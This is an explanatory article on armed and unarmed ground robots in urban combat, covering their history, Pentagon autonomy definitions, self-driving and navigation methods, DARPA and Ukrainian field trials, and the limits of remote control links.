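# Armed ground robots in urban combat: movement, arms, guns and human control

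## What an armed ground robot is and who controls it

An armed ground robot is a vehicle or walking machine that moves on the ground with nobody aboard and carries a gun, a launcher or an explosive charge. Militaries class it as an unmanned or uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV). Most UGVs are unarmed and are used to haul supplies, bring back the wounded, clear mines and dispose of bombs. A human operator usually drives an armed robot and fires its weapons from a distance. Böhm, Nohel and Zahradníček (2026), in *Combat UGVs in Recent Operations*, compared experience from Syria, Gaza and Ukraine and found that many machines described as UGVs are in practice mostly remote-controlled. Software can already do some of the driving and aiming, so a person may control one part of the machine while software controls another.

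### Parts, sizes and jobs

In *Pandora's Box*, a paper for the Naval War College, US Army lieutenant colonel Lisa Shay (2010) described a robot as having sensors, a processor and actuators. The sensors are cameras, thermal imagers for night and smoke, laser or sonar rangefinders, microphones, a compass and a satellite-navigation receiver. The processor turns their data into usable information, such as the presence of a wall one foot ahead. The actuators are the parts that move, including the platform's wheels, tracks or legs and the manipulator, a jointed arm with a gripper or tool at its end. Shay counted a robot as lethally armed only if one of its actuators is designed to kill, which excludes a bomb-disposal robot whose arm could crush somebody's hand.

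On an armed robot, that actuator is typically a gun on a remote weapon station ("turret" for short), a powered mount with its own cameras. A control link, which may use radio, satellite or cable, carries pictures to the operator station and commands back to the robot. The operator station may be a portable terminal or a seat inside another armoured vehicle. Böhm and colleagues argue that the robot makes military sense only as part of this larger system, which also includes the people who supply it and the unit it works with.

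There are no agreed size classes. The two largest American programmes, Future Combat Systems (the US Army's modernisation effort of the 2000s) and the later Robotic Combat Vehicle, each drew up their own. *Future Combat Systems Unmanned Ground Vehicles (UGVs)*, from the Pentagon's test office, describes the first set, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025) describes the second.

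| Programme and class | Planned weight | Planned weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Future Combat Systems, light | about 14 kg, carried in a backpack | none listed |
| Future Combat Systems, medium (armed version) | 2.3 to 3.2 tonnes | two Javelin anti-tank missiles, .50-calibre machine gun |
| Future Combat Systems, heavy (armed version) | 4.5 to 9 tonnes | four missiles, 30 mm gun |
| Robotic Combat Vehicle, light | up to 9 tonnes | self-defence weapons, anti-tank missiles or recoilless weapons |
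| Robotic Combat Vehicle, medium | 9 to 18 tonnes | enough to defeat light to medium armour |
| Robotic Combat Vehicle, heavy | 18 to 27 tonnes | guns able to defeat any known armoured vehicle |

A vehicle classed as "heavy" in one programme would be "light" in the other. The Army expected and accepted the loss of light Robotic Combat Vehicles in battle, but the heavy one was supposed to survive as well as a crewed tank.

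Alexey Tarasov, a land-warfare analyst, surveyed the field in early 2026 for *The Emerging Role of UGVs* and found no evidence that any army had deployed large or medium armed ground robots in Ukraine, Gaza or other current wars. The armed robots he did find mostly weigh under a tonne and carry a 7.62 mm machine gun or a grenade launcher, often with a jammer against drones. They are used for overwatch, perimeter defence, ambush and as fixed firing points, mostly jobs in which the gun stays in one place. People still have to reload and repair them by hand. The same light chassis more often carries cargo, and crews commonly send it forward with supplies and bring it back with a casualty. Other versions lay mines, breach obstacles, carry sensors or jammers, or drive up to a fortification and explode.

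### Who drives and who fires

Teleoperation is the oldest arrangement. A person watches the robot's camera picture over a live link and commands each movement with a control stick. This is simple but requires many people. Shay pointed out that every robot of the time needed its own operator, plus someone to repair it, so a robot force would need at least as many soldiers as an ordinary one.

Automation usually begins with small functions that assist the operator. In one of Shay's examples, a teleoperated robot stops its motors four inches from a wall, and the operator can back it away but cannot drive it forward. Under supervised autonomy, the software carries out a whole task, such as driving to a chosen street corner, while a person watches and can step in. Under full autonomy, the task no longer depends on anyone watching. The label that fits a robot can change with the conditions. A robot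 that drives itself down an empty road may need constant help in a street full of debris. Böhm and colleagues draw on an older framework, ALFUS, which rates autonomy by how difficult the mission is, how difficult the surroundings are and how much humans are involved.

Driving and firing can also have different levels of human control in the same vehicle. The Army planned the two functions separately for the ARV-A(L), the armed medium robot of Future Combat Systems. It wanted a single Autonomous Navigation System, built around a laser scanner and a camera, to drive all its ground robots and steer them around obstacles. According to GAO's *Cancellation of the Army's Autonomous Navigation System* (2012), a review by Congress's audit office, the system was to follow roads, other vehicles or a walking soldier, and to allow remote driving as well. Soldiers on the Army's network were to operate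 the ARV-A(L)'s missiles and machine gun remotely, so better navigation would not have changed who decided whether to shoot.

The Army never finished developing autonomous driving for these vehicles. In Army experiments in 2002 and 2003, experimental vehicles crossed desert and snow but needed human intervention about every 2 km, or every 20 minutes, and by day they drove at a quarter of the speed of crewed vehicles. By the time the Army cancelled the navigation system in 2011, the contractor had shown it avoiding obstacles and following a lead vehicle at moderate speed. These demonstrations used nine stand-in vehicles because the Future Combat Systems vehicles were unavailable. GAO listed higher speeds and safely following a person on foot among the unfinished work, and no independent tester had yet tried the system.

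### The Pentagon's definitions

American policy focuses on how a robot's weapon is controlled and largely leaves out how the robot drives. The governing text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, contains three relevant definitions.

An autonomous weapon system, once switched on, can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a subtype designed to let a person step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Under this definition, software can still find, track and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide a missile to its target, provided the operator chooses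 the targets.

A turret at the end of a street is semi-autonomous if its software outlines three figures, the operator picks one, and the software then tracks that figure and times the burst. It is autonomous if the software picks the figure and fires while the operator watches with a finger on the stop button. The stop button only places it in the supervised subtype. Semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons are popularly described as having a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, respectively. This shorthand can obscure how much control is lost between "in" and "on", because a person "on" the loop no longer chooses the target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the categories depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and little on how sophisticated the technology is. With soldiers choosing its targets, the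 ARV-A(L) would therefore not have been an autonomous weapon, however well it could drive itself.

Because the semi-autonomous definition includes the word "intended", a weapon's category can depend on how a military plans to use it as well as on what it can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes weapons that could run a whole attack alone but that militaries field as semi-autonomous by policy. One is Anduril's Altius drone, whose operator reportedly makes the final decision on each target. Two identical ground robots could likewise fall into different categories because of a software setting or a standing order, and nobody could tell which was which from a photograph. The Directive partly addresses this by counting a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous when determining which systems need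 senior approval.

Just Security takes the Directive's examples of a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, to suggest that "any hostile soldier" would be too broad. The glossary is firmer and excludes any general class of targets, even a particular model of tank. An operator who told a robot to shoot any armed man on the block would not have selected a target in the Directive's sense, and a robot built to act on that order would be an autonomous weapon. Just Security also raises a harder case, which remains open. A commander approves an attack on one tank formation, but the tanks scatter in the twenty minutes before the weapons arrive. It is unclear whether the original choice still covers each tank the weapons then search for. The same problem would arise if fighters on foot split up among several houses.

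The Directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, such as a cargo robot that drives itself through a town. It also excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, and this exclusion seems to cover a teleoperated demolition robot. The wording may change, since a White House memorandum in 2026 told the Pentagon to review and update the Directive within 90 days.

### From teletanks to the Robotic Combat Vehicle

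Armed ground robots date back to at least the 1930s, when the Soviet Union built teletanks, small tanks with machine guns that a crew in a second tank steered by radio. The Soviets used them in the Winter War against Finland in 1939–40 and again when Germany invaded in 1941. From 1942 the German army used the Goliath, a low tracked vehicle, controlled by cable, that carried 60 kg of explosive to its target. It was slow, costly and thinly protected, its cable was a weakness, and it was not considered a success.

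The machines that finally won soldiers over were unarmed. US forces invaded Iraq in 2003 with no ground robots. Brookings' *Military Robots and the Laws of War* puts the number there at 150 at the end of 2004, 2,400 a year later and about 12,000 by the end of 2008. Shay, citing a Pentagon roadmap, gave "at least 6,000" for Iraq and Afghanistan together, so these totals are rough. The common models, PackBot and Talon, weighed 50 to 100 pounds and moved at up to about six miles an hour. Soldiers used them to inspect suspected bombs and to look under vehicles and into caves.

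SWORDS was a Talon robot with an M249 light machine gun that a soldier aimed and fired from a terminal. The Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq* described it as the first armed robotic vehicle that would see combat, although teletanks had done so earlier. Officials stressed that it was not autonomous. Three went to Iraq in June 2007 but never fired a shot in combat. A project official said that the 3rd Infantry Division had used them for surveillance and guard duty. An executive of the manufacturer told Magnuson, in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, that they were stuck in fixed positions behind sandbags, and asked why the gun should not go on a tripod if the robot could not move.

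Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of ground combat systems, said the reason was technical and that the turret had moved without a command. A human controlled the trigger remotely, and Fahey said the gun had never fired by itself, but after the turret moved, "everybody lost confidence in it." He blamed a rushed development that had skipped thorough engineering, and warned that one really bad accident could keep armed robots out of service for 10 to 20 years. Shay wrote two years later that the Army had never publicly explained exactly what happened. The manufacturer later built a successor, MAARS, with a heavier machine gun and four grenade launchers.

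Future Combat Systems was far more ambitious. The Congressional Research Service's *Army Future Combat System (FCS) "Spin-Outs" and Ground Combat Vehicle (GCV)* (2009) describes it as 14 crewed and uncrewed systems linked by one information network. The Army hoped to buy about 300 armed medium robots and several hundred heavy ones, with each heavy robot costing roughly $5 million before weapons and sensors. It began cancelling the programme's vehicles in 2009 and cancelled the ARV-A(L) in 2011.

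The Robotic Combat Vehicle had some of the same problems. Operators in crewed vehicles were to control the robots as scouts and escorts, and the Army hoped that one person might eventually control several. In 2023 the Army narrowed its effort to the light version, and the following year it moved to a single common chassis. After a software assessment in June 2024, an official conceded that "industry is nowhere near where people think in terms of off-road autonomy." Twenty years earlier, the test office had reported a human intervention every 2 km. The Army stopped development in May 2025 because it did not want to commit to one vendor at almost $3 million a vehicle. Two senior officials confirmed the cancellation to Defense Daily, in *Army Ends ITEP, FTUAS, RCV Development*. The Congressional Research Service interpreted the decision as a move towards something cheaper, since the Army still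 said that it needed robotic combat vehicles. Ukraine had already chosen cheaper robots, and its industry delivered 15,000 mostly small ground robots to frontline units in 2025, according to the Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*.

### Why cities attract these machines and resist them

A robot can go ahead of soldiers in a city, where an enemy may be behind any door, on any floor or in a cellar, and whoever turns a corner first may be a few metres from a gun. Shay described the small robots in Iraq and Afghanistan as a mechanical "point man" that entered buildings and tunnels before the soldiers did. If someone shot at the robot, the soldiers learned that the place was unsafe without losing anyone.

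The same surroundings also hinder the robot. Rubble and stairs stop vehicles that cope well with a field, and a camera near the ground shows little of the upper floors. In Shay's 2010 account, concrete, stone and steel weaken the radio signal so badly that the operator in a built-up area has to stay within a few dozen yards. Radios have changed since then, but walls still block signals. Staying so close removes much of the benefit of remote control, since the operator might be across the road from the fight, whereas the operator of an aircraft over Pakistan could sit in Nevada. Böhm and colleagues treat Gaza as a "stress model" because it combines short distances, obstacles, tunnels, poor visibility and difficult communications. They also caution that Gaza offers the least verifiable public evidence of the three wars they compared, so it is more useful for studying the conditions than for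 judging how robots performed in them.

Urban combat takes place among civilians. The law of war permits attacks on fighters but forbids attacks on civilians and on fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to continue. Shay thought commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan should not use lethally armed ground robots at all, first because it was extremely difficult to tell these groups apart there. Her other two reasons were the damage to counterinsurgency, which depends on winning over the population, and the ethics of the military profession. She was writing about teleoperated robots, with a soldier making every decision to fire, so her objection did not depend on autonomy.

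## Moving through streets, rubble and buildings

A robot that drives itself has to detect what is around it, work out where it is, decide which ground will support it and choose a route across it. Separate pieces of software usually handle these jobs many times a second, and an error in one soon causes errors in the others. In a city, streets change overnight and much of the driving may be indoors.

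### How a robot drives itself

Most self-driving ground robots carry cameras and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing how long laser pulses take to reflect back. Many thousands of pulses a second build up a three-dimensional cloud of points. Dust and smoke scatter the light, and much of it passes through shop windows. Ordinary cameras add colour and texture but fail in the dark. AI KIT, a self-driving module that the Ukrainian company TENCORE fits to its TerMIT supply robots, uses a thermal camera to detect obstacles at night and in bad weather, according to Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026).

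Jamming disrupts satellite navigation at the front, and roofs and walls block it indoors. Without it, the robot has to estimate its position by adding up its own movements. An inertial unit measures acceleration and rotation, and software integrates the acceleration twice to get distance. A constant error *b* in the measured acceleration therefore becomes a position error of ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. If *b* is 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, the estimate is wrong by 18 m after one minute and 1.8 km after ten.

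Counting wheel turns helps until the wheels slip, as they do on rubble. Visual odometry tracks fixed points across camera images and infers the robot's movement from how they shift. Its error grows more slowly, roughly in proportion to distance, but a 1% drift still puts a robot 200 m off after a 20 km drive. To stop the error growing, the software has to compare sensor data with something whose position it already knows, such as a stored map or the shape of the terrain. Inside GNSS's *DARPA's RACER Autonomy Stack Shows Ground Vehicles Can Navigate Without GPS* describes American military work on all these methods as part of a broader shift away from GPS.

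A robot without a map can build one as it moves, using simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). The software fits each new scan onto the growing map and uses the fit to correct the robot's estimated position. When the robot returns to a place it has already mapped, the software uses the mismatch between the old and new scans to measure how far the estimate has drifted, then corrects the earlier positions along the path. Identical floors in an apartment block can cause errors because their scans look almost the same, and a false match makes the software merge the two floors in the map.

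The software commonly divides the map into small cells and rates how hard each is to cross from its slope, step height and roughness. Judging by shape alone can lead to errors, because tall grass reflects laser pulses much as a solid bank does. When off-road, AI KIT searches for a route or for tracks left by other vehicles, then applies preset rules to decide whether the robot can proceed. It assesses an obstacle's size and nature without identifying the object. That may be enough for a fallen tree or a wrecked car in a field, but in a street the system may not distinguish a wounded person from another obstacle of similar size.

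Holes are harder to detect than walls. From a camera 1 m above the ground, a wall 1 m high and 10 m away fills nearly 6 degrees of the view, while a trench 1 m wide at the same distance fills about half a degree. Shell craters, open cellars and the tops of staircases are hard to detect for the same reason.

A path planner then searches the cells for the route with the lowest total penalty, and a faster local planner chooses steering and speed for the next few metres. The easiest route for a vehicle may cross an enemy's field of view. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, therefore began adding tactics to the planner of its off-road programme, RACER, and consulted soldiers on what to include, according to its *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024).

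If the wheels turn but the camera picture doesn't change, the software registers that the robot is stuck. The robot can then back out, mark the spot as impassable and plan a new route, or call the operator. This works well enough in a laboratory, but at the front, a robot that stops to try again is an easy target for an FPV drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers using its onboard camera and that often carries an explosive.

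### Wheels, tracks and legs

Wheels are simple, efficient on roads and fairly quiet with electric motors, but they have trouble climbing steps higher than their radius. Tracks spread the weight over soft ground and bridge small gaps. To climb stairs smoothly, a track must always rest on at least two step edges. On steps 18 cm high and 28 cm deep, the edges are about 33 cm apart, so the track needs to be at least 66 cm long. PackBot, a small robot that US troops used in Iraq, has flippers, which are short extra tracks that swing forward to lengthen the robot. Tracked vehicles skid when they turn, which wastes energy and makes their measurement of distance travelled less reliable.

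Legs need only separate footholds, so a walking robot can step across debris that would stop a wheeled one. But it carries less, uses energy even while standing and can fall over. In the table below, the figures for S-MET and LS3 are US military requirements, and those in the other two rows come from the manufacturers.

| Robot | Moves on | Load | Endurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-MET, a US Army supply carrier | eight wheels | about 450 kg | 97 km within 72 hours |
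| THeMIS, from Estonia's Milrem Robotics | tracks | 1,200 kg | up to 15 hours with hybrid drive |
| LS3, a Boston Dynamics prototype | four legs, petrol engine | about 180 kg | 32 km within 24 hours |
| Spot, from Boston Dynamics | four legs, electric | 14 kg | about 90 minutes |

THeMIS is about 2 m wide and cannot enter a house. Spot is about half a metre wide, fits through an ordinary doorway and climbs steps up to 30 cm high, although it needs an arm to open a closed door. No machine in the table can both carry as much as THeMIS and go where Spot can. LS3, a walking robot, was meant to carry a squad's equipment, but the Marine Corps shelved it in 2015 because its engine was loud enough to give away the squad's position. The Marines also tried Spot, which was quieter but could carry far less.

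A robot that has to return can use only half its range on the way out. Ukraine's Plastun has an official range of 25 km, but its working radius in combat was 10 to 12 km, according to dev.ua's *Instead of an infantryman with 30 kg on his back*. The outlet presents this as a gap between specification and reality, but the return trip explains most of it, since half of 25 km is 12.5 km.

Legged robots have improved quickly since LS3, largely because engineers now train the walking software by trial and error in simulation before using it on a real machine. In 2022 researchers at ETH Zurich reported that their four-legged ANYmal had hiked up a Swiss mountain trail, climbing 120 m in 31 minutes without a fall. Its software combined a map of the ground with the forces and movements measured in the legs, and relied on the leg measurements when snow or vegetation made the map unreliable. In 2025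 a much faster robot from South Korea's KAIST ran over stepping stones at about 4 metres per second, jumped a 1.3 m gap and ran along a vertical wall. An earlier KAIST robot had finished a marathon on one battery charge in November 2024, in about four hours and twenty minutes, so Spot's 90 minutes is not a physical limit. But that robot ran on roads without a payload, which is weak evidence of how long a robot could climb through rubble with a rifle on its back.

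### Trials underground and in a mock town

Of DARPA's big competitions, the Subterranean Challenge, which ran from 2018 to 2021, was the most like exploring an unknown building. Teams sent robots into tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces to find objects such as backpacks, phones and heated mannequins that stood in for survivors. Only one person per team could supervise the robots during a run. A find counted only if the team reported its position to within 5 m, so a robot whose map had drifted could photograph a mannequin without scoring. A team led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory won the February 2020 round, which was held in an unfinished nuclear power station in Washington State.

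The final, in September 2021, combined all three settings in a cavern under Louisville, Kentucky. In the deciding one-hour run, the two best teams each found 23 of 40 objects. CERBERUS, which relied heavily on ANYmal robots, won the $2 million first prize on a tie-break over CSIRO Data61, an Australian team with tracked robots, Spots and drones. The results were impressive for robots working in the dark with almost no human help, but both teams missed 17 objects even with no enemy in the tunnels.

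OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) was another DARPA programme, on how a small infantry unit could direct up to 250 small aircraft and ground robots among city buildings. The commander chose a tactic, such as surrounding or searching a building, and software assigned robots to the work, so the commander did not steer individual machines. Teams tested this in military training towns, where printed tags represented clues and threats. At the last field experiment, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, Raytheon BBN reported that one operator had controlled 130 real and 30 simulated vehicles. Researchers at Oregon State University estimated the commander's workload from body sensors and found that it passed the overload threshold for only a few minutes at a time.

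Much of the OFFSET swarm flew, and drones can fly over rubble, so the trials were better evidence about supervision than about driving. They also had no real firefight, in which the commander would have had to decide what to shoot as well as where to search.

### RACER and off-road driving

In 2021, DARPA began RACER (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency) to produce driving software that would work on any vehicle with suitable sensors. DARPA tested the software on two-ton wheeled buggies and 12-ton tracked machines similar in size to planned robotic combat vehicles.

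In late 2023, two teams ran the buggies on military training areas in Texas that they had never used before, with no practice runs or sensor data from the area. DARPA counted more than 30 successful runs of 3 to 10 miles, over 150 miles in all, at speeds of up to 30 miles an hour and with nobody aboard. Runs at night went equally well. The heavy tracked machine had an easier task, following a set route for over 30 miles.

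The Texas runs look like great progress over the Army's experimental vehicles of twenty years earlier, which needed frequent human help. The amount of progress is hard to judge because DARPA's announcement gives no intervention rate, and a top speed doesn't show how fast the vehicles went on average. Only months later, an Army assessment of industry's off-road software was much less favorable.

By the end of the programme, the software could drive off-road without GPS or a mapped route, according to DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026). In October 2025, an Army engineer brigade used the heavy machine with a rocket-propelled line charge, which clears a lane through a minefield. In November, soldiers playing the enemy in a large exercise in California sent the buggies on long-range reconnaissance.

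DARPA considers the perception software its most significant achievement. It predicts ground that the sensors cannot yet show, much as a driver nearing the crest of a hill assumes that the road continues, and becomes more cautious when something does not fit. Retraining it for new terrain takes a day instead of weeks. That is fast for an army moving from desert to forest but slow for a street that artillery hit an hour ago, where the assumption that the road continues may well be false. The trials that DARPA described were off-road, so they do not show how well the software would work in a ruined city.

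Four vehicles from the programme drove and searched for targets in a demonstration at Fort Knox on 15 October 2026. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes one vehicle climbing a hill with the help of satellite images while the others waited. It stopped halfway up when it detected a possible target, and two more vehicles moved up in support before a simulated rocket strike on a target about 300 yards away. The software did the driving and much of the searching, but the decision to attack stayed with an operator, who could review what the vehicles had found and choose whether to launch an explosive drone. The demonstration took place on an army range, and satellite images would be far less useful inside a building.

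### A 20 km drive near the front

Ukraine has since tried autonomous driving in combat conditions. On 28 October 2026 the Lava regiment of the National Guard's Khartiia corps announced that a supply robot had driven itself along most of a nearly 20 km route in the Kharkiv sector. LB.ua's *Військові полку Лава вперше провели успішну місію НРК під керуванням штучного інтелекту* (2026) reported the announcement the same day. Some outlets covered the drive as news a month later, so it is easy to misdate to November. They include Euromaidan Press, whose headline for Mukhina's *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (2026) included the words "no one steering".

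24 Канал's *Уперше український НРК з ШІ здійснив місію в бойових умовах*, a fuller account from a Ukrainian broadcaster, reports that the supply robot drove 93% of the route autonomously and that an operator took over for 1.4 km. Another robot had first scanned the route with lidar to build a 3D model. The supply robot followed this model while its cameras detected the road, the verges and obstacles. The operator could correct the route and set the robot's speed on individual stretches. Andriy Kopach, who commands the regiment's ground robot battalion, expects that one soldier will eventually supervise several robots this way.

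InternetUA's *Понад 90% бойового маршруту на ШІ* (2026), which drew on an interview with Kopach, reports that the operator took over before a patch of dense vegetation. It also reports that, because of difficult terrain and barriers, the software can currently manage on average only 20–30% of typical routes. This could mean 20–30% of each route or of all routes, but either way the 93% came from an unusually suitable route. Robots on active parts of the front usually survive only three or four missions. The hope is that an operator who does not have to steer will have more time to watch for mines, ambushes and FPV drones.

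Lava's claim to have been first is doubtful. TENCORE told Militarnyi that TerMIT robots with AI KIT had completed a 17-hour combat mission with the Achilles brigade in late August, two months earlier. Militarnyi's account omits the distance and how often a person intervened, so the two drives' performance cannot be compared.

TENCORE's wider claims are also unclear. Its chief executive, Maksym Vasylichenko, said in Militarnyi's *TENCORE’s Autonomous AI KIT Module Enables Over 30% Savings in UGVs* (2026) that a robot with the module continues its mission after losing both signal and position data. Citing a regiment commander's statistics, he also said AI KIT had saved more than 30% of the unit's "assets". Three weeks later the company said it was still working on movement without an operator, communications or GPS, and that most missions customers had asked for needed this ability. Perhaps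 the existing module runs a short preset routine after losing signal, and the newer work is meant to cover whole journeys. By November TENCORE had delivered more than 20 kits to combat units and scheduled another 210, so there may soon be better evidence.

### Why a building is harder than a known route

The scan made Lava's task easier. The robot could match its sensor readings against the stored model to keep its position error from building up over 20 km. Because another robot had already covered the ground, the software did not have to work out from scratch where a vehicle could go. Lava mostly had to stay on course and detect what had changed since the scan.

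Civilian self-driving companies use the same shortcut. In November 2026 the US Army began a trial of commercial self-driving vehicles at Fort Benning, a base with ordinary roads and no enemy. Nieberg (2026) reported in *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas* that people would drive the vehicles for the first few weeks to collect data for the maps.

An army can rarely map an enemy-held building in advance, so the robot would have to explore, usually by driving to the edge of the area it has mapped, scanning what lies beyond and choosing the next edge. Its map would not show whether a corridor ahead ends in a wall, whether the floor on the next storey will hold, or what is behind a closed door. Even a good floor plan may be wrong once the defenders have piled furniture on the stairs or knocked holes between apartments. A scouting robot also has to survive long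 enough to make a map, which is plausible on a supply road but much less so in a defended stairwell.

### Armed four-legged robots

Walking robots are the obvious candidates for stairs and rubble, and several militaries have put guns on them. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed a remote-controlled four-legged robot with an automatic rifle on its back during Golden Dragon, a joint exercise with Cambodia. A Chinese soldier said in the broadcast that such robots could replace people in urban combat for reconnaissance and strikes. In 2025 Chinese media showed heavier "robot wolves" of about 70 kg in drills with infantry, and the army displayed them at a parade in Beijing that September. The footage shows that the Chinese military can mount a rifle on a walking robot and fire it in an exercise, but not that the robot could find its own way through a building.

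American trials began with a trade-show exhibit in October 2021, when Ghost Robotics, a Philadelphia company, displayed its Vision 60 robot with a 6.5 mm rifle made by SWORD International. In 2023 Marines in California tested a rocket launcher on a smaller robot, reportedly made by the Chinese company Unitree. Unitree had joined Boston Dynamics and four other robot makers in a 2022 pledge not to arm their general-purpose robots. Marine special operations forces confirmed in 2024 that they were evaluating Vision 60s, some with gun turrets, but stressed that weapons were only one of the uses they were considering. That year the Army also tested a rifle-armed Vision 60 against drones at Fort Drum, New York, and sent one to a test range in Saudi Arabia.

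These were exhibits, exercises and evaluations, not combat. Such robots have routinely been used for unarmed jobs, such as the perimeter patrols that Vision 60s began at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida in 2021, partly because of their load limit. An M249 light machine gun weighs about 7.5 kg without ammunition, which is more than half of what Spot can carry, and the powered mount, its cameras and the ammunition add to that weight.

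## The control link and what happens when it fails

Nearly all the robots described so far need a working control link for at least part of each trip. Video takes up almost all of the link's capacity, while steering commands and data such as position and battery charge take up very little. When the link weakens, the picture therefore usually degrades first. It turns blocky or freezes while the robot still responds to commands, so the operator is driving over ground they can no longer see properly.

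### Driving on an old picture

Many Ukrainian ground robots use Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. A terminal on a robot may get as little as 10 megabits per second, and the resulting poor video limits the robots to about 10 km/h, according to Pultarova's *SpaceX Starlink internet isn't fast enough for Ukraine's combat robots*. At that speed, a robot needs two hours to cross a 20 km zone where FPV drones can attack it at any moment. Vadym Burukin, who runs the drone start-up Huless, told Pultarova that fast driving takes at least 30 frames per second. At 20 km/h, a robot moves 19 cm between frames at 30 frames per second and 56 cm at 10 frames per second. The 10 km/h figure is approximate, and robots can exceed it. On one 64 km evacuation, a robot averaged 13 km/h and reached 29 km/h, according to Ukrinform's *AFU use robotic complex to evacuate wounded soldier from enemy-controlled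 territory*.

Each video frame also reaches the operator late, and the operator's command takes time to reach the robot. The robot moves during this delay by its speed multiplied by the total delay. At 20 km/h, or 5.6 metres per second, a total delay of half a second comes to 2.8 m. If the screen shows an open cellar 2.8 m ahead, even an instant command to stop reaches the robot only as it arrives at the edge. The robot travels further while the operator reacts and while it brakes.

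Delay also makes steering unstable. An operator correcting a drift to the left keeps turning after the robot has straightened, because the picture still shows the drift, and then has to steer back. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (Khalil and Kwon, 2026) reports 180 simulated drives at 30 km/h with a lane-keeping program in place of a person. The car finished every route when its video was 150 milliseconds late, but fewer than half when it was 225 milliseconds late. The car travels about 60 cm in those extra 75 milliseconds. Delaying the commands as well made it fail sooner.

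People can compensate by slowing down. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, had ten volunteers steer a simulated robot with a joystick while the commands arrived up to 500 milliseconds late. Speed and accuracy first fell significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds, although brain recordings showed extra mental effort at shorter delays. The researchers suggest that a system should allow at most 400 milliseconds, so the half-second delay in the example is too long by that standard. The study is weak evidence for an exact limit because it tested only ten young volunteers, whose robot was not under fire.

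Both experiments held the delay constant within each run, which makes the link look better than it would in real use. Earlier research summarised in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) suggests that remote drivers cope better with a small, steady delay than with a highly variable one. A driver can learn to steer early to make up for a fixed delay, but not when the delay jumps every time the robot passes behind a building.

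### Distance, walls and jamming

In open air, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. Near the ground it can fall with the fourth power, because the wave that bounces off the ground partly cancels the direct one. Doubling the distance then leaves a sixteenth of the power. A small robot's antenna is seldom much more than a metre above the ground, so its signal falls at this faster rate, and every wall in the way weakens it further.

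Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, calls communication the most important and most difficult problem for ground robots. He says in Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware* that they have more trees and buildings between them and their operators than aerial drones do. Jorge Rivero, who drove a Talon robot for an American bomb-disposal team in Afghanistan in 2013, wrote for the Modern War Institute that his team regularly lost the link around buildings and ditches, and that this was the most common reason a mission failed. When the link failed, the team leader had to walk up to the bomb and disarm it by hand.

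A jammer adds noise at the receiver, so reception depends on the strength of the wanted signal relative to the noise. As a robot drives towards the enemy, its operator's signal weakens and the enemy's jamming gets stronger. The operator's receiver is farther back, so video may still come through after the robot has stopped receiving commands. Jammers on the robot's own side can also disrupt the link, and Rivero lists this among the Ukrainian operators' problems.

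### Five ways to carry the signal

| Link | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct radio | cheap, with little delay | hills and buildings block it, and an enemy can jam it or locate the transmitter |
| Relay aircraft | sees over obstacles | a crew has to keep it in the air, and an enemy can shoot it down |
| Mesh network, in which radios pass messages along | can route around a lost radio | each hop adds delay and uses up capacity |
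| Satellite | works far beyond the horizon | needs open sky and depends on whoever runs the service |
| Optical fibre | radio jamming has no effect, and the video is sharp | limits the distance, and can snag or break |

A relay reaches farther than direct radio mostly because its antenna is higher. On smooth ground, the horizon in kilometres is about 3.6 times the square root of the antenna's height in metres. That gives 3.6 km for an antenna 1 m up and 44 km for one at 150 m. Burukin gives similar figures for real equipment, with a range of a couple of kilometres from ground to ground and over 40 km with a repeater on a tethered drone 150 m up.

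That gain is much smaller in a city because buildings block the line of sight. Suppose a robot is in the middle of a street 15 m wide, between buildings 20 m high. A relay drone 150 m up has a direct line to the robot from at most 56 m to the side, though it can be much farther away along the street. Beyond that limit, reflections carry some signal around corners, but the link is weaker and less steady. It weakens further when the robot goes indoors.

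A mesh network can keep a robot connected around corners if someone has placed radios there. The Ukrainian company Bravo Dynamics offers one for ground robots that needs no aircraft, according to Khomenko in *Ukraine Unveils New Battlefield Internet That Keeps Ground Robots Online*. The claims about its resistance to jamming are the company's own. If all the radios share one channel, video sent over three hops gets about a third of the channel's capacity.

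Fibre-optic cable avoids the radio problem altogether. Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology incubator, tried it on seven models of ground robot in April 2025. Euromaidan Press' *TWZ* (2025) reports that the robots avoided jamming but kept having trouble with rocks. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) notes that a blast, shrapnel or rough ground can also cut the cable. The German Goliath had the same weakness in 1942. Inside a building, the cable would drag around every corner the robot had passed.

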